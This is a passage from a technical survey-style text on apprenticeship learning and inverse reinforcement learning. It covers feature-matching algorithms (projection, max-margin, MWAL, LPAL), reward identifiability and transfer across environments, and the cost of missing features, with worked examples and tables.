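maximise t subject to w·φ̄_E ≥ w·φ̄ⱼ + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

If t is at most ε, the method stops. Otherwise it computes an optimal policy for w·φ and adds that policy to the list. The method finds the weights by solving the same quadratic program that a support vector machine solves to separate one point from a group of others.

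The output is a list of policies, and for every w in the unit ball at least one of them earns a return within ε of the expert's. Which one depends on w, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the policies can be combined into a mixture, which draws one at random at the start and follows it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. The final margin t, which is at most ε, is the distance from φ̄_E to the feature expectations of the nearest mixture, so this mixture earns a return within ε of the expert's for every w in the unit ball. With k features, it needs at most k + 1 policies.

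The projection method replaces the quadratic program with a formula. It keeps only one mixture, with feature expectations m, and uses the remaining gap g = φ̄_E − m as the weights. Once it has an optimal policy for these weights, with feature expectations φ̄_new, it moves to the point closest to φ̄_E on the line through m and φ̄_new:

m ← m + α(φ̄_new − m), with α = g·(φ̄_new − m) / ‖φ̄_new − m‖².

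Take the expert who chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One feature marks action 1 and another marks action 2, so φ̄_E = (0.7, 0.2). Always taking action 1, 2 or 3 gives (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), respectively. Suppose the method starts from the policy that always takes action 3.

| Round | Weights g | Optimal policy for g | α | New m | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
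| 1 | (0.700, 0.200) | Always action 1 | 0.700 | (0.700, 0) | 0.200 |
| 2 | (0, 0.200) | Always action 2 | 0.134 | (0.606, 0.134) | 0.115 |
| 3 | (0.094, 0.066) | Always action 1 | 0.163 | (0.670, 0.112) | 0.093 |

In round 2, the mixture already takes action 1 as often as the expert does, so all the weight goes to action 2. Adding the policy for action 2 makes action 1 less frequent, so round 3 has to add the policy for action 1 again. The resulting mixture picks one action at the start and keeps to it, with probabilities 0.67, 0.11 and 0.22 for actions 1, 2 and 3. The maximum-margin method finds the same two policies in its first two rounds, but it can then change the proportions of all the policies on its list. It mixes the three policies in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, matches the expert exactly and stops.

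The number of rounds depends on how much each one shrinks the gap. Let d be the size of the gap before a round, and let all features lie between 0 and 1. The new policy is optimal for the weights g, so under these weights it earns at least as much as the expert. Abbeel and Ng show geometrically that the squared gap then falls from d² to at most d²·k/(k + d²), so 1/d² rises by at least 1/k in every round. After T rounds the gap is therefore at most √(k/T), and k/ε² rounds are enough to reduce it to ε. Their bound, which covers both methods, has an additional factor of log(k/ε).

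In practice the methods need far fewer rounds than the bound, which is 640,000 for 64 features and ε = 0.01. Abbeel and Ng ran both methods for about 30 rounds on their 128 × 128 grid with 64 regions, where each action has a 30% chance of failing and moving the agent at random. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and the expert was optimal. Averaged over 40 runs, the two methods converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster.

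A second experiment on the same grid varied the number of demonstrated trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance after only a few, far fewer than the other methods needed, and it needed even fewer when the researchers specified which regions had non-zero rewards. One of the other methods copied the expert's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single action rule for each region and never reached the expert's level, because the expert's best action varies within a region. The comparison somewhat favours Abbeel and Ng's method, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the given features and the score was that of the best policy on the method's list. A user would have to identify that policy without knowing the true reward.

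### The projection method as Frank–Wolfe

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) identifies the projection method as the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard algorithm from 1956 for minimising a smooth convex function over a convex set. At each step, Frank–Wolfe approximates the function linearly at the current point, finds the corner of the set where that approximation is smallest, and moves part of the way there. Here the function is ½‖m − φ̄_E‖², whose gradient is −g. Minimising the approximation therefore means maximising g·φ̄ over all policies, which is the reinforcement learning problem with weights g.

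Known results for Frank–Wolfe then give the bound of order k/ε² without the logarithm. They also require a small correction when φ̄_E comes from a sample. Because φ̄_E may then lie outside the set that policies can reach, α must be kept between 0 and 1 for m to remain a mixture.

The method can be slow because a policy added to the mixture early loses weight only gradually, even if the final solution doesn't need it. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which directly reduce the weight of the policy that does most to keep the mixture away from the expert. The squared distance then shrinks by a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds grows only like log(1/ε). That factor depends on the shape of the set of feature expectations, and it can be very close to one if some corners lie near faces they don't belong to. Away steps clearly sped up convergence in a 5 × 5 gridworld and a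 driving simulator, with ten runs each.

### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses non-negative weights that sum to one. The policy player's payoff is w·(φ̄ − φ̄_E), the learner's advantage over the expert. Their algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights. In each of T rounds it computes an optimal policy for the current weights and then updates the weight of each feature i:

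wᵢ ← wᵢ · β^((φ̄ᵢ − φ̄_E,ᵢ + 2)/4), with β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

It then rescales the weights to sum to one. Since β is below 1, a feature on which the learner does better than the expert loses weight relative to one on which the learner does worse. The output is a mixture that gives each of the T policies the same probability.

Zahavy and colleagues give a short proof that this works. Let v be the largest advantage that the learner can guarantee for all allowed weights, and let φ̄_avg be the average feature expectations of the T policies. Then

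v ≤ average over t of wₜ·(φ̄ₜ − φ̄_E) ≤ min over w of w·(φ̄_avg − φ̄_E) + C√(ln k / T)

for some constant C. The first inequality holds because each policy is the best response to known weights. The second is a general property of multiplicative updates: on average over the rounds, the weights are nearly as unfavourable to the learner as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The mixture's advantage is therefore within the last term of v, whatever the true weights are.

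The number of rounds MWAL needs grows like ln k/ε², where k is the number of features. Doubling the features from 64 to 128 raises this by about a sixth, while the bound for the projection method doubles. MWAL's bound grows more slowly partly because its target is easier. It controls the worst shortfall on any one feature, while the projection method controls the Euclidean distance, which can be √k times as large as the largest gap. MWAL's dependence on ε is no better than the projection method's, and Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of this type cannot improve on 1/ε².

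### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed the rounds altogether. In terms of the occupancy measure μ, the game is a single linear program, which they call LPAL:

maximise B over B and μ, subject to φ̄ᵢ − φ̄_E,ᵢ ≥ B for every feature i, the flow equations, and μ ≥ 0.

The solution μ corresponds to one stationary policy, whose choices depend only on the current state. For the three-action expert, the program raises the probabilities of actions 1 and 2 equally until they sum to 1. The resulting policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and B = 0.05.

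Any mixture of policies has the same value as some single policy, which can be found by averaging the occupancy measures of the mixture's members and computing a policy from the average. A variant, MWAL-Dual, does this by solving a linear program in every round. Syed and colleagues compared the algorithms on gridworlds with an optimal expert, measuring how many seconds each took to reach 95% of the expert's value.

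| Grid | Features | MWAL with policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 10 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL's speed advantage over MWAL is largest when there are many features, because MWAL has to evaluate each new policy on every feature. On the largest grid, LPAL is only two and a half times as fast.

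LPAL did worse when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues built three experts that each took only one feature into account, and scored the learners under 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

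Each expert already does as well as possible on one feature, so no policy can achieve a positive B. Every policy that matches the expert on that feature and is no worse on the others is therefore optimal for the program, and the solver returns one of them. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties well. MWAL has the same guarantee, but it averages policies that are each optimal for some weights, which probably explains why it did better on the features the expert neglected.

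### Small steps instead of full solutions

All the methods so far need a known environment or a full reinforcement learning run in every round. Ho and colleagues replaced the full run with a single improvement step. Their algorithm runs the current policy, computes the worst-case weights g/‖g‖ from the sampled features, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to earn more reward under those weights. It returns one policy, typically a neural network. Its guarantee is weaker. The loss is convex in the occupancy measure but generally not in the policy's parameters, so the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. On 64 × 64 gridworlds, the learned policies still achieved at least 98% of LPAL's performance. With 65,536 states, training took about four minutes, compared with ten for LPAL.

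They also trained a simulated driver on 610 sensor readings and reported that it resembled the human demonstrators. The learner's average speed was close to the aggressive human's (148 km/h against 158) but well below the evasive human's (110 km/h against 150).

Shani and colleagues also take small steps in both the policy and the reward, and they measure the learner's regret during training. Regret is the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert over K attempts at the task, under whichever fixed reward makes it largest. For finite tasks with unknown transition probabilities, they prove that regret is at most of order √K plus a term proportional to K/√N, where N is the number of expert trajectories. As K grows, the bound on the average shortfall per attempt therefore falls towards a limit proportional to 1/√N. The algorithm adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and in their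 simulations regret was consistently lower with the bonus than without it. Even a learner that only has to follow an expert needs to explore, because it will sometimes stray into states the expert never showed and has to learn how to get back.

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies a learner that sees only the feature vectors the expert produced, not the expert's actions, but can interact with the environment. One could learn to drive this way from a video that shows the car's movements but not the driver's use of the pedals and wheel.

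### Are the final weights the expert's reward?

The weights these algorithms learn are generally not the true weights. The performance guarantee doesn't require them to be, because policies with the same feature expectations have equal value under every reward linear in the features. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore presents feature matching as a replacement for recovering the true weights.

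The three rounds worked out above show how much the two goals can differ. The gap remaining after round 3 is (0.030, 0.088), which the algorithm would use as its weights for round 4. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal with true weights (1.946, 0.693), which reproduce its choice probabilities exactly. With these true weights scaled to length one, the expert earns 0.727 per step and the mixture earns 0.669, a difference within the guaranteed 0.093, so the learner is already reasonably good. But the algorithm's weights rank action 2 above action 1, the reverse of the expert's preference, only because the mixture still takes action 2 too rarely. With the algorithm's weights scaled to length one, the expert earns 0.415 per step, slightly less than the 0.423 that a uniformly random agent would earn.

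The maximum-margin method matches the expert perfectly here, so the largest margin is zero, and only w = (0, 0) attains it.

The weights w are more informative when a single policy that is optimal for w matches the expert. The expert then earns nearly the maximum possible under w, so w·φ is close to a reward under which the expert is exactly optimal, though it is only one of many such rewards.

For example, in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the learner drove at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than the other cars, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the learner's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including careful driving, hitting as many cars as possible, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic. After 30 rounds, the researchers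 inspected the policies and selected one for each style.

There was no true reward to score the policies against, but every selected policy visibly reproduced the style of its demonstration. The careful driver and the learner both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The driver had no collisions, and the learner had a collision rate of 0.0001. When the driver aimed for other cars, the driver's collision rate was 0.117 and the learner's was 0.133, although the learner spent only 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the driver.

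Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense. For the careful driver, collisions had a weight of −0.077 and the right lane had the largest positive lane weight, 0.032. But for the driver who always stayed in the middle lane, the right lane had a weight of −0.510 and driving off the road on the left had a weight of −0.011. Taken literally, these weights mean that the driver would much rather leave the road than change to the right lane. The driver did neither, so the demonstration contains no evidence of that preference. Many sets of weights favour the middle lane enough to produce the same behaviour, and the algorithm's earlier rounds determined which set it reported.

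MWAL and LPAL are designed to find a policy, but they also give an approximate answer to the inverse problem. Zahavy and colleagues distinguish finding a policy that does well for all weights from finding weights that minimize the best policy's advantage over the expert. The average of MWAL's weights over all rounds approximately solves the second problem, and so do the multipliers on LPAL's feature constraints. For the three-action expert, these weights are (0.5, 0.5). They make the expert as close to optimal as any allowed weights can, but they value actions 1 and 2 equally even though the expert takes action 1 three and a half times as often.

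The entropy-regularised objective, J(w·φ) − w·φ̄_E, differs in that its minimiser is itself an estimate of the reward. At the minimum, the soft-optimal policy for w matches the expert's feature expectations, so no mixture of policies is needed. In the example, an exactly optimal learner switches from always taking one action to always taking another as the weights change, and it could reproduce the expert's probabilities only when the actions tie.

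| Method | Weights on actions 1 and 2 | Learner's action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, after three rounds | (0.030, 0.088) | (0.67, 0.11, 0.22) |
| Maximum margin, at the end | (0, 0) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
| LPAL, from its multipliers | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| Entropy-regularised, no penalty | (1.946, 0.693) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |

Ziebart and colleagues point out that their maximum-entropy method estimates the reward while keeping the performance guarantee of the earlier methods. A squared penalty on the weights makes them proportional to the remaining gap, as in the projection method, but the learner is still soft-optimal for exactly those weights. The reward estimate relies on the expert being soft-optimal too, and it need not be unique. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the data leave the weights undetermined in exactly the directions where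 the soft-optimal value has no curvature.

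## When the features determine the reward, and whether it transfers

Restricting the reward to weighted sums of features can remove the ambiguity left by potential shaping, but only if the features are suitable. Suppose a researcher knows a soft-optimal expert's policy exactly, the expert reaches every state, and the true reward has the form w·φ. Two weight vectors w and w' lead to the same policy exactly when their rewards differ by a shaping reward, that is, when

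(w − w')·φ(s,a) = f(s) − γE[f(s')]

for some function f of the state. The weights are therefore unique if and only if no non-zero combination of the features is a shaping reward.

If some combination of the features is zero everywhere, one feature is redundant and different weights describe the same reward, which is harmless. If a combination equals a nonzero shaping reward, the class contains different rewards that explain the expert equally well.

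### Testing the features before seeing the expert

In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turned this condition into a rank test. The test uses two matrices. The columns of the first are the features, and the columns of the second are the n shaping rewards obtained by setting f to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. If the rank of the two matrices side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks, only one reward in the class fits the expert. The test requires the transition probabilities but no demonstrations. With n states and k actions, a policy has only n(k − 1) independent entries, so at most that many independent features can pass.

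For the expert who chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the only shaping rewards are constants, and at most two independent features can pass. Let one feature mark action 1 and another mark action 2. Every combination gives action 3 a reward of zero, so the only constant in the class is zero and the weights are unique:

w₁ = ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 ≈ 1.946 and w₂ = ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

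With a third feature marking action 3, the three features would sum to 1 everywhere, and adding the same number to all three weights wouldn't change the policy. Leaving that feature out anchors the reward of action 3 at zero. If the true reward of action 3 is 5, the two weights are still unique and still fit perfectly, but all three rewards are 5 too low. So even when the test shows that the class contains only one candidate, the true reward may be outside the class.

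*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, derives the same condition from the curvature of the soft-optimal value J(w·φ), for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the weights. For any direction v in weight space, vᵀHv is the expected sum of the squared advantages over the steps of the task, under the reward v·φ. The advantage of an action is how much more of that reward the agent collects by taking the action and then following its policy than by following its policy throughout. A shaping reward adds up to the same total whatever the agent does, so its advantages are all zero and J has no curvature in that direction. Conversely, if every advantage is zero, then v·φ(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s')], where V is the value function for v·φ, so v·φ is a shaping reward.

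In the three-action example, H is the covariance matrix of the two features. Its rows are (0.21, −0.14) and (−0.14, 0.16), and its determinant is 0.014, so no direction is flat. The paper proves that the flat directions are the same at every weight vector. Before collecting any demonstrations, a researcher can therefore compute H for a uniformly random agent and learn which weights the demonstrations could determine.

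If the weights are unique, a penalty has no tie to break, and the only reason left to use one is sampling error.

Known limits on the expert's behaviour add another ambiguity. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent with one state and two actions has rewards (0, 2) but may take action 2 at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, a soft-optimal agent would take it 88% of the time, so the limited agent takes it exactly 75%. It would do the same whenever action 2's reward exceeds action 1's by at least ln 3, about 1.10. The rank test covers such cases if one adds the limited quantities, here the frequency of action 2, as extra columns beside the shaping rewards.

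### What changes when the environment changes

A penalty that picks one reward from a shaping family makes no difference to behaviour in the environment where the expert acted. To see what it does elsewhere, let r be the true reward and let the penalty select r + f(s) − γE_P[f(s')], where E_P averages over the original transitions P. In a new environment with transitions P', the added term splits into two parts:

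(f(s) − γE_P'[f(s')]) + γ(E_P'[f(s')] − E_P[f(s')]).

The first part is a shaping reward in the new environment, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The second is a real bonus for actions that now lead to states with higher f than before. Suppose γ = 0.9 and f is 10 at home and 0 on the road. If an action used to lead home half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the agent receives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 that is unrelated to what the expert wanted. Under a norm penalty, f is chosen to make the reward small under the original transitions, so this bonus would be small only by luck.

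The bonus vanishes for every possible change only if f is constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a strong form of this. Even if we consider only environments arbitrarily close to the original, the rewards that fit the expert all lead to the same behaviour in every one if and only if they differ only by constants. They show this by finding two such environments whose shaping rewards have only the constants in common. With more than one state and no restriction on the reward, a single expert can therefore never guarantee exact transfer.

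A linear class that passes the rank test and contains the true reward does guarantee transfer, because the recovered reward is then the true one. They tested this in a 6 × 6 gridworld with four moves, where a move fails 10% of the time. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and two rectangular areas had limits on how often the agent could visit them. They used two classes, one with a feature for each of the 20 edge cells, which passed the test, and one with a feature for each of the 36 cells, which failed. After learning a reward from the expert's exact occupancy measure, they removed the limits and retrained the agent.

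| Method | Loss with the limits | Loss after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 features, limits included in the model | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| 36 features, limits included in the model | Below 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| 20 features, limits ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 36 features, limits ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The class that passed the test transferred almost perfectly. Failing the test did little harm, and ignoring the limits did far more. With 36 features, a method that ignores the limits can fit the expert's avoidance of the two areas by giving them low reward, and that low reward remains when the limits are gone.

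A second experiment used the 36 features and between 10 and 10,000 sampled trajectories. Constraining the weights to an L1 ball gave rewards much closer to the true one than an L2 ball did, probably because the true reward is non-zero in only two cells. The radii, 1 and 1/√2, were exactly the L1 and L2 norms of the true reward, so a researcher who doesn't know that reward couldn't choose them as well.

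### Rewards that depend only on the state

A popular restriction lets the reward depend on the state but not on the action. This is a linear class with one indicator feature per state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite Amin and colleagues (2017) for the idea that this restriction can determine the reward up to a constant. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and extract a reward from the classifier. They prove that this method recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if the transitions are deterministic and satisfy a condition called decomposability.

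If two state-only rewards fit the same expert, the shaping formula gives their difference as f(s) − γE[f(s')], which cannot depend on the action. The expected value of f at the next state must therefore be the same for every action available in s. With deterministic transitions, this means f takes the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Under decomposability, a chain of states connects any two states, and the agent can reach each pair of neighbours in the chain from some common state in one step. So f is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

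When transitions are random, each pair of actions in a state has a difference vector, which is one action's vector of next-state probabilities minus the other's. A state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when these difference vectors, taken over all states and pairs of actions, span n − 1 dimensions. This means the actions must influence where the agent goes in enough different ways.

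In 2024 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave an example with two states, 0 and 1, two actions, and γ = 0.9. The next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action the agent takes. The true reward r is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Since the expert's actions affect neither the next state nor the reward, it acts uniformly at random. It would do the same under any other state-only reward, including −r, because every state-only reward is a shaping reward here.

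Suppose we now train an agent on −r in a new environment where actions do matter. In state 0, action 0 keeps the agent there and action 1 moves it to state 1, which it can never leave. Under the true reward the agent should move to state 1, but the agent trained on −r has about a 96% chance of staying in state 0 at each step. It loses 4.81 in discounted reward and entropy, out of a possible 16.2, measured without the factor 1 − γ. The published description of this environment has state 1 in place of state 0, which would give a loss of only 1.14, but the published figure fits the version described here.

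Most penalties would not select −r. The zero reward also explains this expert, and every norm penalty selects it. An agent with zero reward acts at random in the new environment too, but it loses only 0.18, partly because state 1 is permanent, so even a random agent gets there quickly.

The rank test does not protect against this kind of failure. For example, a class with a single feature that marks action 0 in state 0 passes the test, and its only solution is a weight of zero, which explains the expert perfectly. The true reward isn't in the class, but nothing in the expert's behaviour reveals that.

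### Two experts with the same reward

Instead of restricting the reward, a researcher can observe experts who share a reward but act in different environments. Each expert determines the reward up to the shaping rewards of its own environment. Together, two experts determine it up to the shaping rewards common to both environments, which always include the constants. Cao and colleagues and, later, Rolland and colleagues (2022) studied when the constants are the only shaping rewards in common. This happens exactly when the two environments' matrices of shaping rewards, placed side by side, have rank 2n − 1. This is the highest possible rank, because the combined matrix has 2n columns and the constants always make one redundant.

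This condition is easy to satisfy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any two environments, an arbitrarily small change to them is enough to make it hold. That should raise suspicion, because a tiny change to the environments can then eliminate complete ambiguity while barely changing the experts' behaviour.

Their 2024 example illustrates the problem. Suppose a second expert has the same reward r, in an environment where the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except after action 0 in state 0, when the probability is 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every positive β, so exact knowledge of both policies would rule out −r. For β = 0.1, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 47.6% of the time, and an agent with the reward −r would take it 52.4% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 1,200 visits to state 0. For β = 0.01, the frequencies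 are 49.8% and 50.2%, and it takes about 130,000 visits.

An algorithm that accepts rewards under which the experts are nearly optimal may therefore accept −r, which loses 4.81 in the new environment. The first expert is exactly optimal for −r, and for β = 0.1 the second falls short by only 0.013.

### Measuring how different the environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until none remain. For the shaping rewards of two environments, the first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second angle, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size measures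 how far the condition is from failing, which a rank does not.

In the example, θ₂ is 3.8° for β = 0.1 and 36° for β = 0.75, the largest value allowed. The angle is small for small β even though the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and about 0.25 in the other. Changing that probability by the same amount for every state and action adds the same constant to E[f(s')] everywhere, so the set of shaping rewards does not change. The angle depends on whether the actions have different effects in the two environments.

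Suppose each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent trained on this reward in any environment whatever is within

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

of optimal for the true reward, where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the task. The proof is mostly geometry. If an expert is nearly optimal for the recovered reward, that reward lies within some small distance d of the true reward's shaping family in that expert's environment. In the plane, this would put it inside a narrow strip around a line. Two experts give two strips that cross at the true reward, and the recovered reward lies in the diamond where they overlap. The far corner of the diamond is at distance d/sin(θ₂/2), so the diamond becomes very long when the strips are nearly parallel. For β = 0.1, the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 900. For β =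 0.75 it is about 11, and for perpendicular directions it would be 2.

The other constants make the guarantee far too loose to give a useful numerical bound. With Shannon entropy, the bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), because a soft-optimal agent may take bad actions so rarely that their rewards hardly affect its behaviour. In the two-state example, the multiplier on ε̂ exceeds 10¹⁴ even before including the angle. A version of Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential term. The guarantee is more useful for choosing which experts to observe. One can compute the angles from estimated transition probabilities, and the resulting error in their sines is at most proportional to the error in those estimates.

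A similar result covers transfer from a single expert. The loss in a new environment is then at most

(2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between two rewards in the allowed class. The second term remains even if the expert's policy is known exactly, since it covers the damage that a bad choice among equivalent rewards can do. Two things reduce it, a new environment close to the old one and a smaller class of rewards. Similar environments therefore make transfer from one expert safe, but a pair of experts in similar environments teaches little more than one of them would.

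They tested the two-expert result in a gridworld with wind. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one cell further, to the north for one expert and to the east for the other. The algorithm trained a separate learner in each environment but fitted a single reward, with the sum of its absolute values limited to 1. They tested transfer to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where the effects of the four actions were swapped. Raising β from 0.01 to 1 increased θ₂, and the recovered rewards came closer to the true one and transferred better to both test environments, as the theory predicts. Each setting used ten independent samples of demonstrations, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories per expert.

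### Choosing the reward for its intended use

Sometimes a second expert isn't available and no restriction on the reward is credible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to accept the ambiguity and prepare for the worst case. They criticise the usual practice of taking some feasible reward and treating it as the true one, because nothing justifies the choice and nobody learns how much it might cost. Their method starts from the use. Let L(r,x) be the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r. If the use is planning in a new environment, x is a policy and L is its shortfall there from the best policy for r. The method chooses the x that minimises

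max over feasible r of L(r,x).

This minimum measures how poorly the demonstrations serve the intended use. If it is too high, the researcher knows to collect more data. Lazzati and Metelli observe that many imitation algorithms already follow this rule, including Abbeel and Ng's, which uses worst-case weights.

The two-state example shows how the rule differs from a fixed penalty. Lazzati and Metelli keep rewards between 0 and 1, so the reward of state 1 minus that of state 0 can be anything from −1 to 1. For a fixed policy, the loss is convex in the reward, so the worst case is at one of the two ends, r or −r (up to a constant). The table gives the losses in the new environment, including entropy as before.

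| Reward used for training | Chance of staying in state 0, per step | Loss if the truth is r | Loss if the truth is −r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 21% | 0 | 1.24 |
| −r | 96% | 4.81 | 0 |
| Zero (any norm penalty) | 50% | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| −0.35 in state 1 (robust choice) | 66% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The robust choice gives state 1 a mildly negative reward, which lowers the worst possible loss from 0.84 to 0.58. Moving to state 1 is irreversible, so an agent that doesn't know whether it is good or bad should be slow to enter it. In another environment the robust reward would be different, whereas the norm penalty would still return zero.

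For planning, the robust policy is always soft-optimal for some feasible reward, because preparing for several possible rewards amounts to optimising a weighted average of them, and an average of feasible rewards is also feasible. Like a penalty, the robust method therefore picks one member of the feasible set, but it uses the new environment to choose it. But Lazzati and Metelli show that when the goal is instead to output a reward close to the true one, the best worst-case answer can lie outside the feasible set.

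Unlike a fixed penalty, the rule requires knowing the new environment in advance and solving a harder optimisation problem. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm also handles only one use, estimating how much better one policy is than another. The answer depends heavily on the bounds placed on the reward. Without bounds, the worst-case loss in the example would be infinite, since every multiple of r explains the expert. The rule also gives implausible rewards as much influence as plausible ones. If r were nine times as likely as −r, the zero reward would lose 0.25 on average and the robust choice would lose 0.58.

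A fixed penalty is more practical when the reward has to serve several purposes or ones not yet known. Once a new environment is known, a researcher can keep the penalised reward and compute its worst-case loss there. In the example this loss is 0.84, and no method could have brought it below 0.58, so a better penalty could remove only about a third of it. The rest arises because the demonstrations contain no information about whether the expert prefers state 1.

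## Missing features and the number of demonstrations

Learning a reward from a small class takes few demonstrations because there is little to estimate, but the class may exclude the true reward. If no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, the problem is misspecified, and more demonstrations can't fix it. Matching the expert perfectly on the chosen features doesn't show that the features are complete.

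Take the expert who chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the only feature marks action 1. The entropy-regularised fit worked out earlier gives action 1 a reward of 1.54 and the learner the probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). It matches the feature exactly, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert and the learner is small:

0.2 log(0.2/0.15) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.017.

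Under the true reward, (1.946, 0.693, 0), the learner earns only 0.035 less per step than the expert.

If action 1 is removed, a soft-optimal agent with the true reward would choose action 2 twice as often as action 3. The learned reward is the same for both, so the learner chooses each half the time and earns 0.116 less per step. The missing feature did little harm in the original problem because the agent chose action 1 most of the time.

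The harm can be much greater. Suppose the expert's probabilities are 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, perhaps because action 3 is dangerous. The expert still takes action 1 with probability 0.7, so the fit stays the same, and the learner is 150 times as likely as the expert to take action 3.

### The closest policy in the class

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that even when the class excludes the truth, the fitted weights give the policy in the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert. This divergence averages over what the expert does, so it heavily penalizes a learner for rarely doing something the expert often does, but may only slightly penalize it for sometimes doing what the expert avoids. The divergence is therefore poorly suited to applications in which the expert's main skill is avoiding disasters.

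The closest policy also depends on the environment. The fitted weight of 1.54 is a compromise between action 1's true lead over action 2, which is 1.253, and its true lead over action 3, which is 1.946. If action 2 disappears, the weight is too small, and the learner takes action 1 with probability 0.82, while an agent with the true reward would take it with probability 0.875. If action 3 disappears instead, the weight is too large, and the learner still takes action 1 with probability 0.82, while an agent with the true reward would take it with probability 0.78.

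The learner's total error splits neatly into two parts. Let w* be the best weights in the class and ŵ the weights estimated from a sample. If no bound on the weights gets in the way, the learner with weights w* matches the expert's true feature expectations. The loss J(w·φ) − w·φ̄_E involves the expert only through those expectations, so moving from w* to ŵ raises it by the same amount as if the learner with weights w* were itself the expert. Hence

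divergence(expert, learner ŵ) = divergence(expert, learner w*) + divergence(learner w*, learner ŵ).

The first term on the right is the error from the missing features, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The second term comes from sampling error. In the three-action problem, where each demonstration is a single choice, its average size is about d/(2n), a classical result for d features and a large number n of demonstrations. The table compares the one-feature class, which has a permanent error of 0.017, to a class that also has a feature for action 2 and therefore contains the true reward.

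| Demonstrations | Average divergence, one feature | Average divergence, two features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 30 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

With fewer than about 30 demonstrations, the wrong class, which lacks the second feature, predicts the expert better than the right one, although the formula is rough for such small samples. With 30 demonstrations, there is about a 4% chance that the expert never takes action 3, in which case the two-feature weights grow without limit unless the researcher bounds or penalises them. This makes the small class look even better. The comparison covers only predictions in the original environment, so a researcher who expects the environment to change has reason to include the second feature with fewer demonstrations.

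### What a missing feature can cost in reward

Performance guarantees require less than a match in behaviour. Write the true reward as w·φ(s,a) + e(s,a), where the features cannot express the residual e, and let ε_R be the largest absolute value of e. The expert's expected reward then exceeds the learner's by

w·(φ̄_E − φ̄) + e·(μ_E − μ).

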